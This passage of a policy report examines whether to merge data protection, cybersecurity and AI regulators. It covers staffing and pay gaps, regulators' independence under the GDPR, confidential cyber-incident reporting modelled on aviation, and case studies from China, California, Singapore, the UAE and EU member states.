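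The finding has several possible explanations. A larger authority can hire more economists, but it also handles more famous cases, which may improve its reputation with the people who rate it. Governments that care about competition policy may also both fund their authorities well and leave them alone. The authorities in the study mostly did one kind of work, so the study is better evidence for giving a regulator more staff than for merging it with others. An authority that grows from 100 competition specialists to 300 can deepen its expertise, but merging three agencies of 100 people each adds no expertise in any one subject.

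Koop and Hanretty also found that authorities with more formal independence had better reputations. Merging a data protection authority into a larger agency could do as much harm as good if it also put the authority under closer government control.

### The shortage of AI specialists

For AI, governments' shortage of experts is a bigger problem than how to divide them up. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140. That total overstates its regulatory staff, because some of the office's six units promote AI or support research. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone, and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. The office had 36 model evaluators, while METR, a private organisation that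 tests frontier models, had about 30 staff and concentrated almost entirely on the risks of AI agents.

Gardhouse and colleagues also compared base salaries, converted to US dollars:

| Employer | Technical roles | Policy and legal roles |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 | $49,000 to $74,000 for policy; $58,000 to $101,000 for legal |
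| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 | Not compared |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some above $724,000 | $199,000 to $290,000 |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the AI Office's disadvantage, because EU officials pay a separate EU tax instead of national income tax and many receive an allowance for living abroad. But the company figures leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary. No government will match that, though Britain has come much closer than Brussels.

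The UK institute pays engineers roughly twice as much as policy staff, while the AI Office puts both on the same scale. In a merger, separate scales could damage morale, as they did at the Care Quality Commission, while a single scale would lead many of the engineers to leave.

The AI Office is part of a large institution, the European Commission, but hiring has not been easy. It has to follow the Commission's rules, and Gardhouse and colleagues describe slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff. Even some leadership posts stayed empty. A government that moves AI specialists into a big regulator should therefore check which hiring rules will apply to them, since these may matter more than the budget.

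EU countries are recruiting from the same small pool of experts as Brussels. A German draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 posts for the country's AI authority. If all 27 member states tried to build a serious testing team, most teams would be weak, and they would take people from each other and from the AI Office. This is a good reason to do the most difficult testing in one place for the whole EU, but not a good reason to merge different regulators within each country.

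In the United States the main problem has been the loss of staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was not merged with another agency, but it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025 through dismissals and offers of pay to people who resigned. The AI Safety Institute, the government's main team for testing frontier models, lost its first director in February 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission more focused on industry and national security. Being part of a larger department did not protect either body when priorities changed.

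Specialists also need a lot of computing power to test a frontier model, and regulators may not want to run sensitive tests on a commercial cloud service, particularly one owned by a company they regulate. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office would get comparable resources. A regulator of lifts or medical devices could hardly justify buying that much computing power for itself, so this is one of the stronger reasons for testing AI centrally.

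### Pooling engineers without pooling regulators

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues against a central AI regulator in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. It says the only good reason to create an agency is to supply expertise the government lacks. It accepts that AI has a common technical core and that gathering expertise in that core in one place may have some advantage. But it argues that deciding how to regulate a use of AI requires knowledge of that use, and that the people who understand transport, policing or medicine already work in dozens of agencies. An agency responsible for every use of AI would therefore have to duplicate, on a smaller scale, the expertise of the whole government.

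The history of the Care Quality Commission supports R Street's argument. If inspectors of care homes struggle to judge hospitals, an AI engineer will struggle to judge whether a hospital's diagnostic software is safe. But the argument is weaker for a frontier model, which has no single use when its developer releases it. A transport regulator can examine how a lorry uses the model to steer, and a medical regulator can examine how a clinic uses it to read scans, but neither has a reason to check whether the model can help someone break into a power station. An agency can also know its industry without employing anyone who can test software.

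Regulators without their own engineers have to rely on outside experts. Zenner and Koomen warn that these experts sometimes have undisclosed ties to the companies under scrutiny, so a shortage of staff can lead to regulatory capture. They also report that most EU countries lack the expertise to supervise either the AI Act or the NIS2 cybersecurity rules.

One answer is a shared technical unit that tests systems for several regulators but leaves the decisions to them. The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) includes an American version among its options. It was published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. A regulator would send an AI system to a government-funded research centre, which would examine it and make a recommendation. Several agencies would fund the centre's basic budget, and companies that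 submitted systems would pay fees. Outside organisations run such centres for the US government, so the centres can usually offer better salaries than the civil service. Their permanent staff would also remember earlier cases.

The memo compares this with cheaper ways to get expertise. Fellows on short postings from companies and universities would bring recent knowledge but take it with them when they left, and a company might not want to show its system to someone who will soon return to a competitor. Part-time contract work would disrupt experts' careers less, but contractors might not have enough hours for a difficult review.

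The main risk of a shared unit, according to the memo, is that regulators would simply approve whatever it recommended. An employment regulator with no engineers would find it hard to do anything else, since it couldn't tell a careful test from a careless one. Each regulator would therefore need at least two or three people who could ask the unit the right questions and challenge its answers. With hiring software, for example, the unit can measure how often a system rejects women, but the employment regulator has to decide which applicants to compare and whether the employer has a lawful reason for any difference in rejection rates.

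Regulators would also compete for the unit's time. If it had 40 engineers and worked on whatever seemed most urgent, work on frontier models might occupy them all and the employment regulator might wait for years. The government could guarantee each of three regulators ten engineers and keep ten for emergencies, but it would lose some flexibility and therefore part of the saving from pooling.

A shared unit would nevertheless avoid much of the damage that mergers do to expertise. Lawyers and inspectors would keep their employers, colleagues and specialisms, so fewer would have a reason to leave. The unit could have its own pay scale without putting engineers and complaint handlers in the same organisation. The UK AI Security Institute already has many of the necessary skills. But a shared unit is also easy to cut. If the regulators' only engineering team had suffered CISA's losses, they would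 all have lost a third of their technical help in the same year.

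## Where data protection, cybersecurity and AI oversight pull against each other

Three regulators can share a team of engineers as long as their jobs are compatible. But some of the jobs in data protection, cybersecurity and AI oversight conflict over how closely the government should control the agency, what a company can safely admit to it, and how long anyone should keep records of what people do online.

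### Who can give the agency orders

Article 52 of the GDPR requires every data protection authority to act with "complete independence". Its members may not seek or take instructions from anyone. The authority chooses its own staff and has its own public budget, and the government must give it enough money to do its work. Under Articles 53 and 54, members serve for at least four years, and a government can dismiss them early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

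These rules matter most when the authority investigates the government, because police forces, tax offices and public hospitals hold some of a country's most sensitive data.

Cybersecurity agencies are usually much closer to ministers. Britain's NCSC is part of an intelligence service, and CISA belongs to the US Department of Homeland Security. Germany's agency answers to the interior ministry and France's to the prime minister's office. This makes sense because many attackers work for foreign governments, warnings about them often rely on secret intelligence, and publicly blaming another country is a diplomatic decision. Ministers also need an agency that will follow orders during an emergency such as an attack on the power grid.

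AI regulators fall in between. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and without bias, but it has no comparable rules on dismissing their heads. The EU's own AI Office is part of the European Commission, which is politically accountable to the European Parliament. CERRE cites a 2022 speech by Didier Reynders, then the EU's justice commissioner, who said the Commission could not enforce data protection law as it enforces the rules for large platforms, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority. By the same reasoning, the AI Office could not take over data protection cases unless it left the Commission.

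### The Hungarian supervisor who lost his job

A government can also threaten a regulator's independence by reorganising it. In September 2008 András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor for a six-year term. A new data protection authority replaced his office on 1 January 2012, when a new constitution took effect. Jóri had to leave on 31 December 2011, almost three years early. On the prime minister's proposal, the president appointed Attila Péterfalvi to head the new authority for nine years.

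The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's highest court. Hungary argued that EU law protected the authority's work, not one person's job, and that the new authority took no instructions. It added that Jóri disliked the new model and had said he would not accept the post. It also argued that reinstating him would mean removing his successor early, the same thing the Commission was complaining about.

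Hungary lost *Commission v Hungary* (2014), in which the CJEU held that governments may change how they organise data protection but must let the supervisor finish the term. If a government could end a term by restructuring the office, supervisors might start deciding cases to please the government, which the court called "prior compliance". The court noted that the old and new bodies had essentially the same tasks and that the new one had taken over the supervisor's open files. Hungary should have made transitional arrangements for the supervisor, Jóri, who had never officially resigned.

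The court's argument about incentives is convincing, since a fixed term doesn't protect a regulator if the government can cancel it by renaming the office. But the court ruled in April 2014, when Jóri's original term had less than six months left, so the ruling was more useful as a warning to other governments than as a remedy for him. The GDPR has since replaced the 1995 directive that the court applied, but it kept the phrase "complete independence" and added detailed rules on terms and dismissal, so a government that tried the same thing today would probably lose too.

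Two earlier rulings limit who can oversee a merged agency. In 2010 the court ruled against Germany, where state governments oversaw the authorities that supervised private companies. Germany had argued that these authorities only needed to be independent of the companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Independence of EU Data Protection Authorities*. Peers (2014) explains that Austria lost in 2012 because its authority was formally part of the civil service, which could make it appear biased. The court treats even the risk of political influence as a problem, so a ministry could not justify its control over a merged agency by promising never to use that control.

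None of this forbids a merger. Hungary's new authority handles access to government information as well as data protection, and a data protection authority could also regulate AI. The government could time the merger for the end of the data protection commissioner's term. A commissioner halfway through a six-year term has three years left, about as long as Britain took to create Ofcom. If the merger happened sooner, the government could put the commissioner in charge of data protection at the new agency, with the same powers, until the term ended.

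The difficulty comes from adding a cybersecurity agency that takes orders from a minister. If the minister directs the head of the merged agency on cyber defence, and the head also sets the privacy staff's budget, the minister has indirect influence over privacy cases. Making the head independent would remove that influence, but the government would then lose control of its cyber defence.

Independence has a drawback even for a regulator that never handles an emergency. CERRE points out that enforcement always involves some policy choices, and that elected politicians need a legitimate way to tell a regulator their priorities. A government could publish general priorities for the AI regulator while staying out of individual cases.

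### Whether victims will ask for help

Clients have asked the law firm Slaughter and May whether the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) will pass what they tell it to the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The firm's note, *ICO and NCSC sign joint MOU setting out how they will work together*, says it will not. If the two bodies merged, anything a company told the NCSC would also go to the data protection regulator.

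Suppose an intruder has entered a company's systems through a server that staff forgot to update, and expert help would save the company £2 million. If the company asks for help from an agency that can also issue fines, it has a 20% chance of a £15 million fine. If it keeps quiet, the agency has a 5% chance of finding out and imposing the same fine. Asking for help therefore adds £2.25 million to the company's expected fines, which is more than the help is worth, so it keeps quiet. If the helper can neither fine the company nor tell anyone who can, asking adds nothing to the expected fines, so the company asks for help.

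A merged agency could try to get the same result by halving fines for companies that asked for help. Asking would then cost the company only an extra £750,000, so it would ask. But it would have to trust the agency to apply the discount months later, after the company's staff had explained exactly what they did wrong.

A company often has to notify the data protection authority of a breach anyway, so a separate agency that helps with breaches can't keep the whole event secret. But the company can tell that agency things the notice may leave out, such as who ignored warnings about the server and which other servers have the same fault.

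### How American aviation separated the two jobs

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

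The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had agreed that NASA would receive the reports. The FAA had recognised that its enforcement role would "discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976, and the FAA agreed to fund it.

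The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a system for reporting aviation safety problems to NASA. Pilots, mechanics or anyone else can describe what went wrong on a form with a separate strip for their name. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it, normally without keeping a copy, and its analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

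The stamped strip also helps the person who sent it. If a pilot reports a mistake to NASA within ten days and the FAA learns of it from another source, the FAA can still find a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and did not involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence, and if the pilot had no violations in the previous five years.

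NASA has received over 2.3 million reports. It received an average of 11,000 a month in 2025, according to AIN (2025). In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and sent out 36 hazard alerts, or roughly one for every 246 reports. A system that received only a few hundred reports a month might therefore rarely find anything urgent.

### Confidential reports of cyberattacks

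Britain's NCSC made a similar promise in its 2023 memorandum with the ICO. The memorandum is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy notes, but the NCSC would break the Intelligence Services Act 1994 by passing on victims' reports, according to The Record. The NCSC won't say whether a company has to notify the ICO. The ICO, in turn, will let companies deal with the NCSC and their own technicians first immediately after an attack (Lewis Silkin (2023)). In September 2024 the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious cybercrime, made almost the same promise, as Slaughter and May reported.

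The ICO shares information with the NCSC more freely than the NCSC does with the ICO. It gives the NCSC anonymous totals and will share details of a particular incident if it is nationally significant, according to Edgar. The ICO also agreed to look for ways to show that companies that work with the NCSC will pay smaller fines.

The United States has put similar protections into a statute, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require companies in critical sectors to report serious attacks and ransom payments to CISA. According to the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, neither federal nor state regulators may take action against a company using information they got solely from such a report. The public can't obtain the report through freedom of information laws, and nobody can use it as evidence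 in court. The same goes for documents the company created only to prepare the report. The company's ordinary records have no such protection, so a regulator that obtains them another way can still use them.

A company that doesn't report has less protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Noncompliance with required reporting*, CISA can ask it for information and issue a subpoena if it doesn't answer. CISA may then give what it learns to regulators or prosecutors. Like the stamped strip in aviation, this gives companies a reason to report before they are asked.

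Under an exception to CIRCIA's ban on regulatory use, a regulator that lets companies meet its own reporting requirement by sending a report to CISA may use that report for enforcement. Combining reports this way would save companies some paperwork, but it would also give them a reason to have their lawyers edit everything they tell CISA. An EU portal that forwarded one report to both a response team and a data protection authority would create the same problem.

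These protections have not yet been applied to the companies the law was written for. CISA proposed its detailed rules in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing them. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until the rules take effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

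| System | Who receives the report | Whether a regulator can use it against the sender | What the sender gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation reports | NASA | No, except for accidents and crimes | Anonymity, and often no penalty for an honest mistake |
| UK cyberattack reports | NCSC | Only if the victim lets the NCSC pass it on | Expert help, and possibly a smaller fine |
| US cyberattack reports under CIRCIA | CISA | No, unless the regulator accepts it in place of its own report | Confidentiality, and protection from lawsuits over the report |

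### Does a separate helper hear more?

The aviation figures show that a separate recipient can attract many reports. They don't show how many the FAA would have received on its own, because the programme also offered anonymity and protection from penalties. American airlines also run safety programmes in which an FAA representative sits on the committee that reviews employees' reports. Employees use those too, so a regulator can apparently earn some trust if its promises are specific enough.

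Aviation is also an imperfect guide to cyberattacks. A pilot's report is useful without the pilot's name, but a cybersecurity agency can't help a victim it can't identify. Pilots mostly report near misses, whereas a company that calls the NCSC may already have lost its customers' data and be facing lawsuits. The company has more to lose from being frank, which makes it more valuable to have a helper separate from the regulator. But it also needs help urgently, so it may call whoever can provide it, even if that is also the regulator.

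Lewis Silkin wrote in 2023 that the memorandum's effectiveness "remains to be seen". A useful measure would be the share of victims who had already called the NCSC when it discovered the attack through its own intelligence. This would be better than counting calls, because the number of calls also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose the NCSC discovers 200 attacks this way in a year and 80 of the victims had already called, a rate of 40%. If the rate fell to 25% after a merger with the ICO, victims would probably have become more reluctant to call.

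### Keeping conversations to catch misuse

People working in the three fields also disagree about what a company should do with its data. Suppose a chatbot developer handles 10 million conversations a day. Each year 100 criminal groups use the chatbot to prepare cyberattacks, and each group has about 200 conversations with it, spread over several accounts. The developer's security team notices 50 of the groups within 30 days of their first conversation, 80 within 90 days, 95 within a year and all 100 within two years. The team needs to read a group's early conversations to find out what the group was planning, so it wants to keep all conversations for at least a year.

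A cybersecurity agency would probably support the team, because intruders can go undetected for months. An AI regulator would want the same records to check whether the chatbot's safeguards worked. A data protection authority would object that almost all the conversations belong to people who did nothing wrong, and that the GDPR lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for a specific purpose. If a thief copied everything the developer had stored, keeping records for a year instead of 30 days would expose about twelve times as many conversations.

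The developer could also delete most conversations after 30 days but keep suspicious ones for two years. Suppose its software flags one conversation in a thousand as suspicious, including at least one from each of 80% of the groups the team notices late.

| Policy | Conversations in storage | Groups whose early or flagged conversations survive |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for 30 days | 300 million | 50 |
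| Keep everything for 90 days | 900 million | 80 |
| Keep everything for a year | 3.65 billion | 95 |
| Keep everything for 30 days and flagged conversations for two years | 307 million | 90 |

The last policy seems like an easy compromise because it keeps evidence about 90 groups while storing only 2% more than the 30-day policy. The security team would have only the flagged conversations for 40 of those groups, so it would lose some detail.

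A data protection authority would also notice that more than 99% of the flagged conversations come from innocent people, such as novelists researching a plot or students of computer security. The software flags 3.65 million conversations a year, and the criminal groups have only 20,000 in total. The developer would keep innocent people's conversations for two years because the conversations looked suspicious. Staff could check each flagged conversation and delete the innocent ones quickly, but at two minutes each, that would take more than 60 people working full time, and they would be reading strangers' private conversations.

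The data protection authority would also ask who else at the company can open the stored conversations. A developer that wants to train its next model on them has a reason to say it is keeping them for security. An AI regulator looking for misuse might never check who can open them.

CERRE would classify this as a tension between laws rather than a true conflict, which it considers rare. The company can obey both laws but has no guidance on how to balance their aims. Security is a valid reason to keep data under the GDPR, but the law doesn't specify whether that means 30 days or a year. From December 2027, the AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. That exception leaves much of the question open, and an ordinary chatbot may not count as high-risk.

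A court can also disrupt any balance the regulators reach. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, as evidence in copyright lawsuits. The duty to keep new conversations lasted until September.

Testing an AI system for discrimination raises a similar problem. To find out whether hiring software rejects too many applicants from an ethnic minority, a tester needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. Here legislators have done more of the balancing themselves. The AI Act allows developers to use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions, including deleting it afterwards.

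### What they can share, and where a wall is enough

The three kinds of regulator need much of the same information, including what a system does, what data it uses, who has access to it, which suppliers it depends on and how the company has tested it. After an attack, they all need the same timeline. Suppose a company writes separate 30-page assessments of privacy, security and AI risk, and 12 pages of each describe the system. Using one shared description would cut the total from 90 pages to 66, and the company would have only one description to update when the system changes.

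Freshfields' *Regulatory convergence grows across sectors and borders* recommends that companies keep "one dossier" of evidence, risk assessments and audit records for all their regulators. Freshfields is a law firm that sells this kind of advice, but the idea is sensible for facts that a company has to disclose anyway. It is riskier for an internal audit that lists every weakness the company has found, because auditors may record fewer weaknesses if regulators can use the list to set fines.

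Whether the agencies should be separate depends on the conflict:

| Conflict | Would a wall inside one agency be enough? |
|---|---|
| How long to keep conversations | A wall would make it worse, because privacy and security staff have to compare the risks |
| What victims say in confidence | Possibly, if a law bans enforcement staff from using it and victims believe the ban works |
| Freedom from ministers' orders | No, because a minister who directs the agency's head can influence both sides of the wall |
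| Investigating the cybersecurity agency's own use of data | No, because the investigators and the people they investigate would have the same boss |

The separation between victims' confidential reports and enforcement is the hardest to judge. CIRCIA's ban on using reports could in principle apply to two divisions of one agency as well as to two agencies, but a victim can't see whether the divisions obey it. The agency's head might also learn about a company's forgotten server from its report and then approve a fine against the same company. Separate agencies can leak too, but one has to send the information to the other, which tends to leave a record.

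The conflicts over taking orders from ministers and keeping victims' confidences come from the part of a cybersecurity agency that helps victims and works with intelligence services. They apply much less to the inspectors who check whether hospitals and power companies meet their security duties. These inspectors already fine companies, so companies don't confide in them, and they can review audits without a minister's orders. A government could therefore move the inspectors into an independent regulator for data protection and AI, and leave the emergency response staff where they are.

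The inspectors would then have less contact with the helpers, who know how attackers are currently getting in. The helpers could still send them warnings without naming victims. CIRCIA already requires CISA to turn the reports it receives into anonymous warnings for others at risk. An inspector who knows that attackers are exploiting a particular kind of server can check for it at the next hospital.

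## Places that have already combined some of the three fields

Several governments have combined parts of this work, though few separated the staff who help victims from those who inspect companies. The table compares five existing arrangements with a merger that Germany's cabinet proposed in December 2026.

| Place and body | What the body covers | Independence | What stays outside | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
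| China: Cyberspace Administration | Personal data, much of cybersecurity, AI-generated content | None from the Communist Party, to which it belongs | Cybercrime policing, data development | 2014, with more powers in 2016 and 2021 |
| California: Privacy Protection Agency | Personal data, including automated decisions and security audits | A five-member board, whose members their appointers can remove | Frontier AI, help after cyberattacks | 2020; newest rules since January 2026 |
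| Singapore: Infocomm Media Development Authority | Personal data, telecoms, media, voluntary AI guidance | A public body under a ministry | Cybersecurity, personal data held by government agencies | 2016 |
| Italy: National Cybersecurity Agency | Cybersecurity, supervision of AI | The prime minister appoints and can dismiss its head | Personal data, AI in finance | 2021; AI since October 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates: AI and Data Authority | AI strategy, government data, digital services | Reports to the cabinet; a minister chairs it | Data protection in the main financial free zones | Newly approved |
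| Germany: federal data protection commissioner (planned) | Personal data held by companies across the country | Independent, as the GDPR requires | Most AI supervision, cybersecurity, the states' own public bodies | 2028 at the earliest |

### China's regulator for all three fields

China's Cyberspace Administration (CAC) comes closest to a single regulator for data protection, cybersecurity and AI. Xia Hailong, a Chinese technology lawyer, said in Quartz's *How did China's top internet regulator become so powerful* that neither the United States nor the EU had a single department with comparable authority. The CAC started out controlling what people could read online. Most of the history below comes from *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

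| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The government set up the CAC's predecessor within its propaganda system to "clean up" the internet |
| 2014 | The reorganised office took charge of all online content and became the state counterpart of a party office for cybersecurity |
| 2016 | The Cybersecurity Law told it to coordinate cybersecurity work across government |
| 2018 | A restructuring listed it under the party's Central Committee |
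| 2021 | Two laws gave it leading roles in data security and the protection of personal information |
| 2023 | It issued rules on generative AI with six other agencies, and lost some planning work to a new data agency |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) came to regulate AI through its control of online content. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, told Kuo (*In a League of Its Own*, 2023) that the CAC had interpreted its power over online content to cover what AI systems recommend and generate. In 2026 the CAC punished the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking rules on labelling AI content, according to Mills (*China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026).

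The official reason for concentrating these powers is that too many agencies had overlapping jobs. The CAC also runs the secretariat of a party commission on cybersecurity chaired by Xi Jinping, which gives it direct access to the country's leader. But agencies continued to compete. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the CAC initially struggled to control ministries with more resources. Creemers said the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security fought over data protection for years, so few regulations were passed. The 2021 laws were partly an attempt to settle each agency's responsibilities, which a government can do without merging them.

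The case of the ride-hailing company DiDi illustrates what an agency with all these powers can do. DiDi raised $4.4 billion by selling shares in New York in summer 2021. Two days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. It then ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps for illegally collecting personal information. A year later, it fined DiDi $1.2 billion for breaking the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Three separate regulators would have found it hard to act so quickly and with so little visible disagreement.

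DigiChina questions whether the CAC had the authority to do all this. The rules at the time did not clearly cover a company selling shares abroad, and the CAC had already begun the review when it proposed a rule that did. The CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds, so other companies could not learn exactly what DiDi had done wrong. DigiChina also suggests that the motive may have been more political than technical, because DiDi had reportedly gone ahead with the share sale after the CAC asked it to wait.

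Companies have few ways to challenge such a decision. DigiChina found no lawsuit against the national CAC, and a court in Harbin ruled in 2019 that the CAC's local counterpart there was not the kind of body people could sue. Unlike most Chinese agencies, the CAC does not publish its budget or organisation chart. CLAWS's *Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)* (2026), from an Indian military think tank, goes further and describes an organisation that puts party authority above administrative autonomy and individual privacy. India is a strategic rival of China, but the CLAWS account agrees with DigiChina's on the party's control of the CAC.

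In the CAC's favour, it usually publishes draft rules for comment and often writes them with other agencies, according to DigiChina. It has also corrected some mistakes. Creemers said in 2023 that it was revising rules on sending data abroad that had proved too onerous for businesses, and it relaxed them in March 2024.

The merger is also less complete in practice than on paper. Creemers said the national CAC mostly writes rules and leaves the great majority of enforcement to local offices, which vary in skill. The strongest are in technology centres such as Beijing and Shanghai. An office elsewhere may have the same powers but few people who understand AI.

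### What China moved to a new data agency

In 2023 China moved some of the CAC's work to a new National Data Administration under the country's economic planning commission. The government's plan, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), gave the new agency the CAC's work on smart cities, digital public services and the sharing of data between industries and departments. It also transferred the planning commission's work on the digital economy, the national big data strategy and the planning of digital infrastructure. The agency opened in October 2023, according to Xinhua's *China inaugurates national data administration, its significance explained* (2023).

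The plan left data security arrangements broadly unchanged, so the CAC kept almost all of its power to restrain companies. It mainly lost jobs that involved promoting the use of data. In that respect the change resembles the nuclear and oil reforms that separated safety from promotion, although it does not seem to have been a response to a disaster.

The separation is only partial. Creemers called the Cyberspace Administration of China a "cheerleader" for the country's digital industry, and said it oversees an investment fund that takes special "golden shares" in large internet companies. A regulator connected to a company's shareholder may be stricter or more lenient with it, depending on the shareholder's interests.

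### California's three connected rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020, deals with AI and cybersecurity only where they affect personal data. Its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits took effect on 1 January 2026, but much of the work they require is due later.

Suppose a retailer with $200 million in annual revenue keeps records on two million Californian customers and uses software to reject job applicants without human review. From January 2027, the retailer must tell applicants about the software before using it on them and, if they ask, explain how the software reached its decision. The retailer must also let applicants opt out unless it qualifies for an exception, for example by letting them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

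The retailer must also write a risk assessment that weighs the benefits of the software against the risks to applicants' privacy. It must do this before it starts using new software, but it has until the end of 2027 for software it was already using. By April 2028 it must send the agency information about its assessments. Each year, an auditor independent of the security team must check how well the retailer protects personal data, including the applicants' files. For a company of this size, the first audit report is due in April 2028. Smaller companies have until 2029 or 2030.

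Complying with all three rules depends on the retailer knowing what data it has and what it does with them, so it can use one list of its systems for all three. It may also reuse an assessment or audit it prepared for another purpose, if that document covers everything California requires.

But the rules cover only a small part of AI regulation. They apply to automated decisions about things like jobs, housing, education and healthcare, and only if software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. The board narrowed earlier drafts in 2025 after objections from businesses, legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom. A company can now avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a qualified person properly review each result, although the agency may find it hard to tell whether the person reviewed a result or simply approved it.

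The agency has no role under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. California's civil rights regulator has its own rules on discrimination by hiring software, in force since October 2025. The retailer in the example therefore has two state regulators for one piece of software, and the state's attorney general can also enforce the privacy law.

The agency's best-known early cases concerned ordinary privacy rights. In 2025 it fined the carmaker Honda $632,500, partly for demanding too much information from people who wanted to stop the sale of their data. It fined the clothing company Todd Snyder about $345,000 over an opt-out tool that did not work. Later that year the farm supplies chain Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million in a case partly about its failure to tell job applicants about their privacy rights. All three cases predate the new rules, so they show that the agency can enforce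 privacy law but not how it will judge a risk assessment or an audit. The agency also has to run a system, opened in January 2026, that lets Californians ask every registered data broker to delete their data, and it can count those requests more easily than it can measure the quality of an audit.

### Regulators that also promote the industry

Singapore merged its telecoms and media regulators in 2016, and the data protection commission, which had opened in 2013, became part of the new authority. The authority is also responsible for developing the digital economy, and it publishes voluntary AI guidance and testing tools for companies. Voluntary rules like these are common. Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22% were in binding law, and that almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI could act on their findings.

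Cybersecurity stayed with the Cyber Security Agency, which belongs to the prime minister's office but comes under the same ministry as the media authority. In 2018 intruders copied the records of about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a state-owned healthcare group. The Cyber Security Agency helped respond, and in January 2019 the data protection commission fined SingHealth and its technology supplier a total of S$1 million. So a data protection commission inside a body that promotes the industry can still fine a state-owned organisation. The case is weak evidence of how it would treat a ministry, though, because Singapore's data protection law does not apply to government agencies.

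The United Arab Emirates has combined regulation and promotion more openly. Its new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority takes over work from the government's AI office, its digital government regulator and the UAE Data Office, according to Digital Watch's *UAE establishes AI and Data Authority*. The authority, chaired by the minister of state for AI, will write the national AI strategy, manage government data, oversee digital services and set standards for AI and data.

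Most of these tasks involve using AI or encouraging others to use it. Setting standards could become regulation if companies have to follow them, but Digital Watch does not mention any power to inspect or fine companies. Such powers would most likely come from the Data Office, which a 2021 law created to enforce the federal personal data law. If its enforcement role moves too, the official in charge of increasing AI use will also lead the body that decides whether companies have used people's data unlawfully.

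The authority's reach is also limited. It is a federal body, and the federal data protection law does not apply to companies in free zones with their own laws, such as the financial centres in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, which have their own data protection regulators. The merger therefore does not give a bank in Dubai's financial centre a single regulator. Digital Watch writes that the merger "can improve coordination", which is a reasonable prediction, but the authority has no track record yet.

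### How EU countries assigned the AI Act

The AI Act requires each EU country to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale and can order a company to fix or withdraw them. Each country must also name an authority to approve the organisations that certify high-risk systems, and choose one contact point for the public and the EU. Many countries missed the deadline of 2 August 2025.

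In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board argued that data protection authorities should do much of the work of regulating AI. Padín (2024) summarises its reasons in *The regulatory and supervisory labyrinth in the digital agenda for Europe*. Data are central to every stage of an AI system's life, and the authorities are independent and already have some experience with AI. Companies would also have one point of contact, and two regulators would not reach different conclusions about the same system. Padín, a partner at the law firm Garrigues, agrees that the EU should combine more of its digital regulators, because having too many could hold companies back.

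The board's members are the data protection authorities, so it was recommending more work and power for its own members, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong. The point about independence is particularly strong for AI that governments use on their own citizens, and the AI Act partly reflects it. For high-risk AI used in policing, migration and the courts, a country must name its data protection authority or another body with similar guarantees of independence.

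The arguments are weaker for other uses. A data protection authority knows how a company should handle an applicant's file, but it may know very little about whether a lift will stop safely. It may also be too busy with complaints to take on AI inspections.

Governments took the board's advice to very different degrees:

| Country | Lead body chosen or proposed | Role of the data protection authority |
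|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | The data protection authority | Leads |
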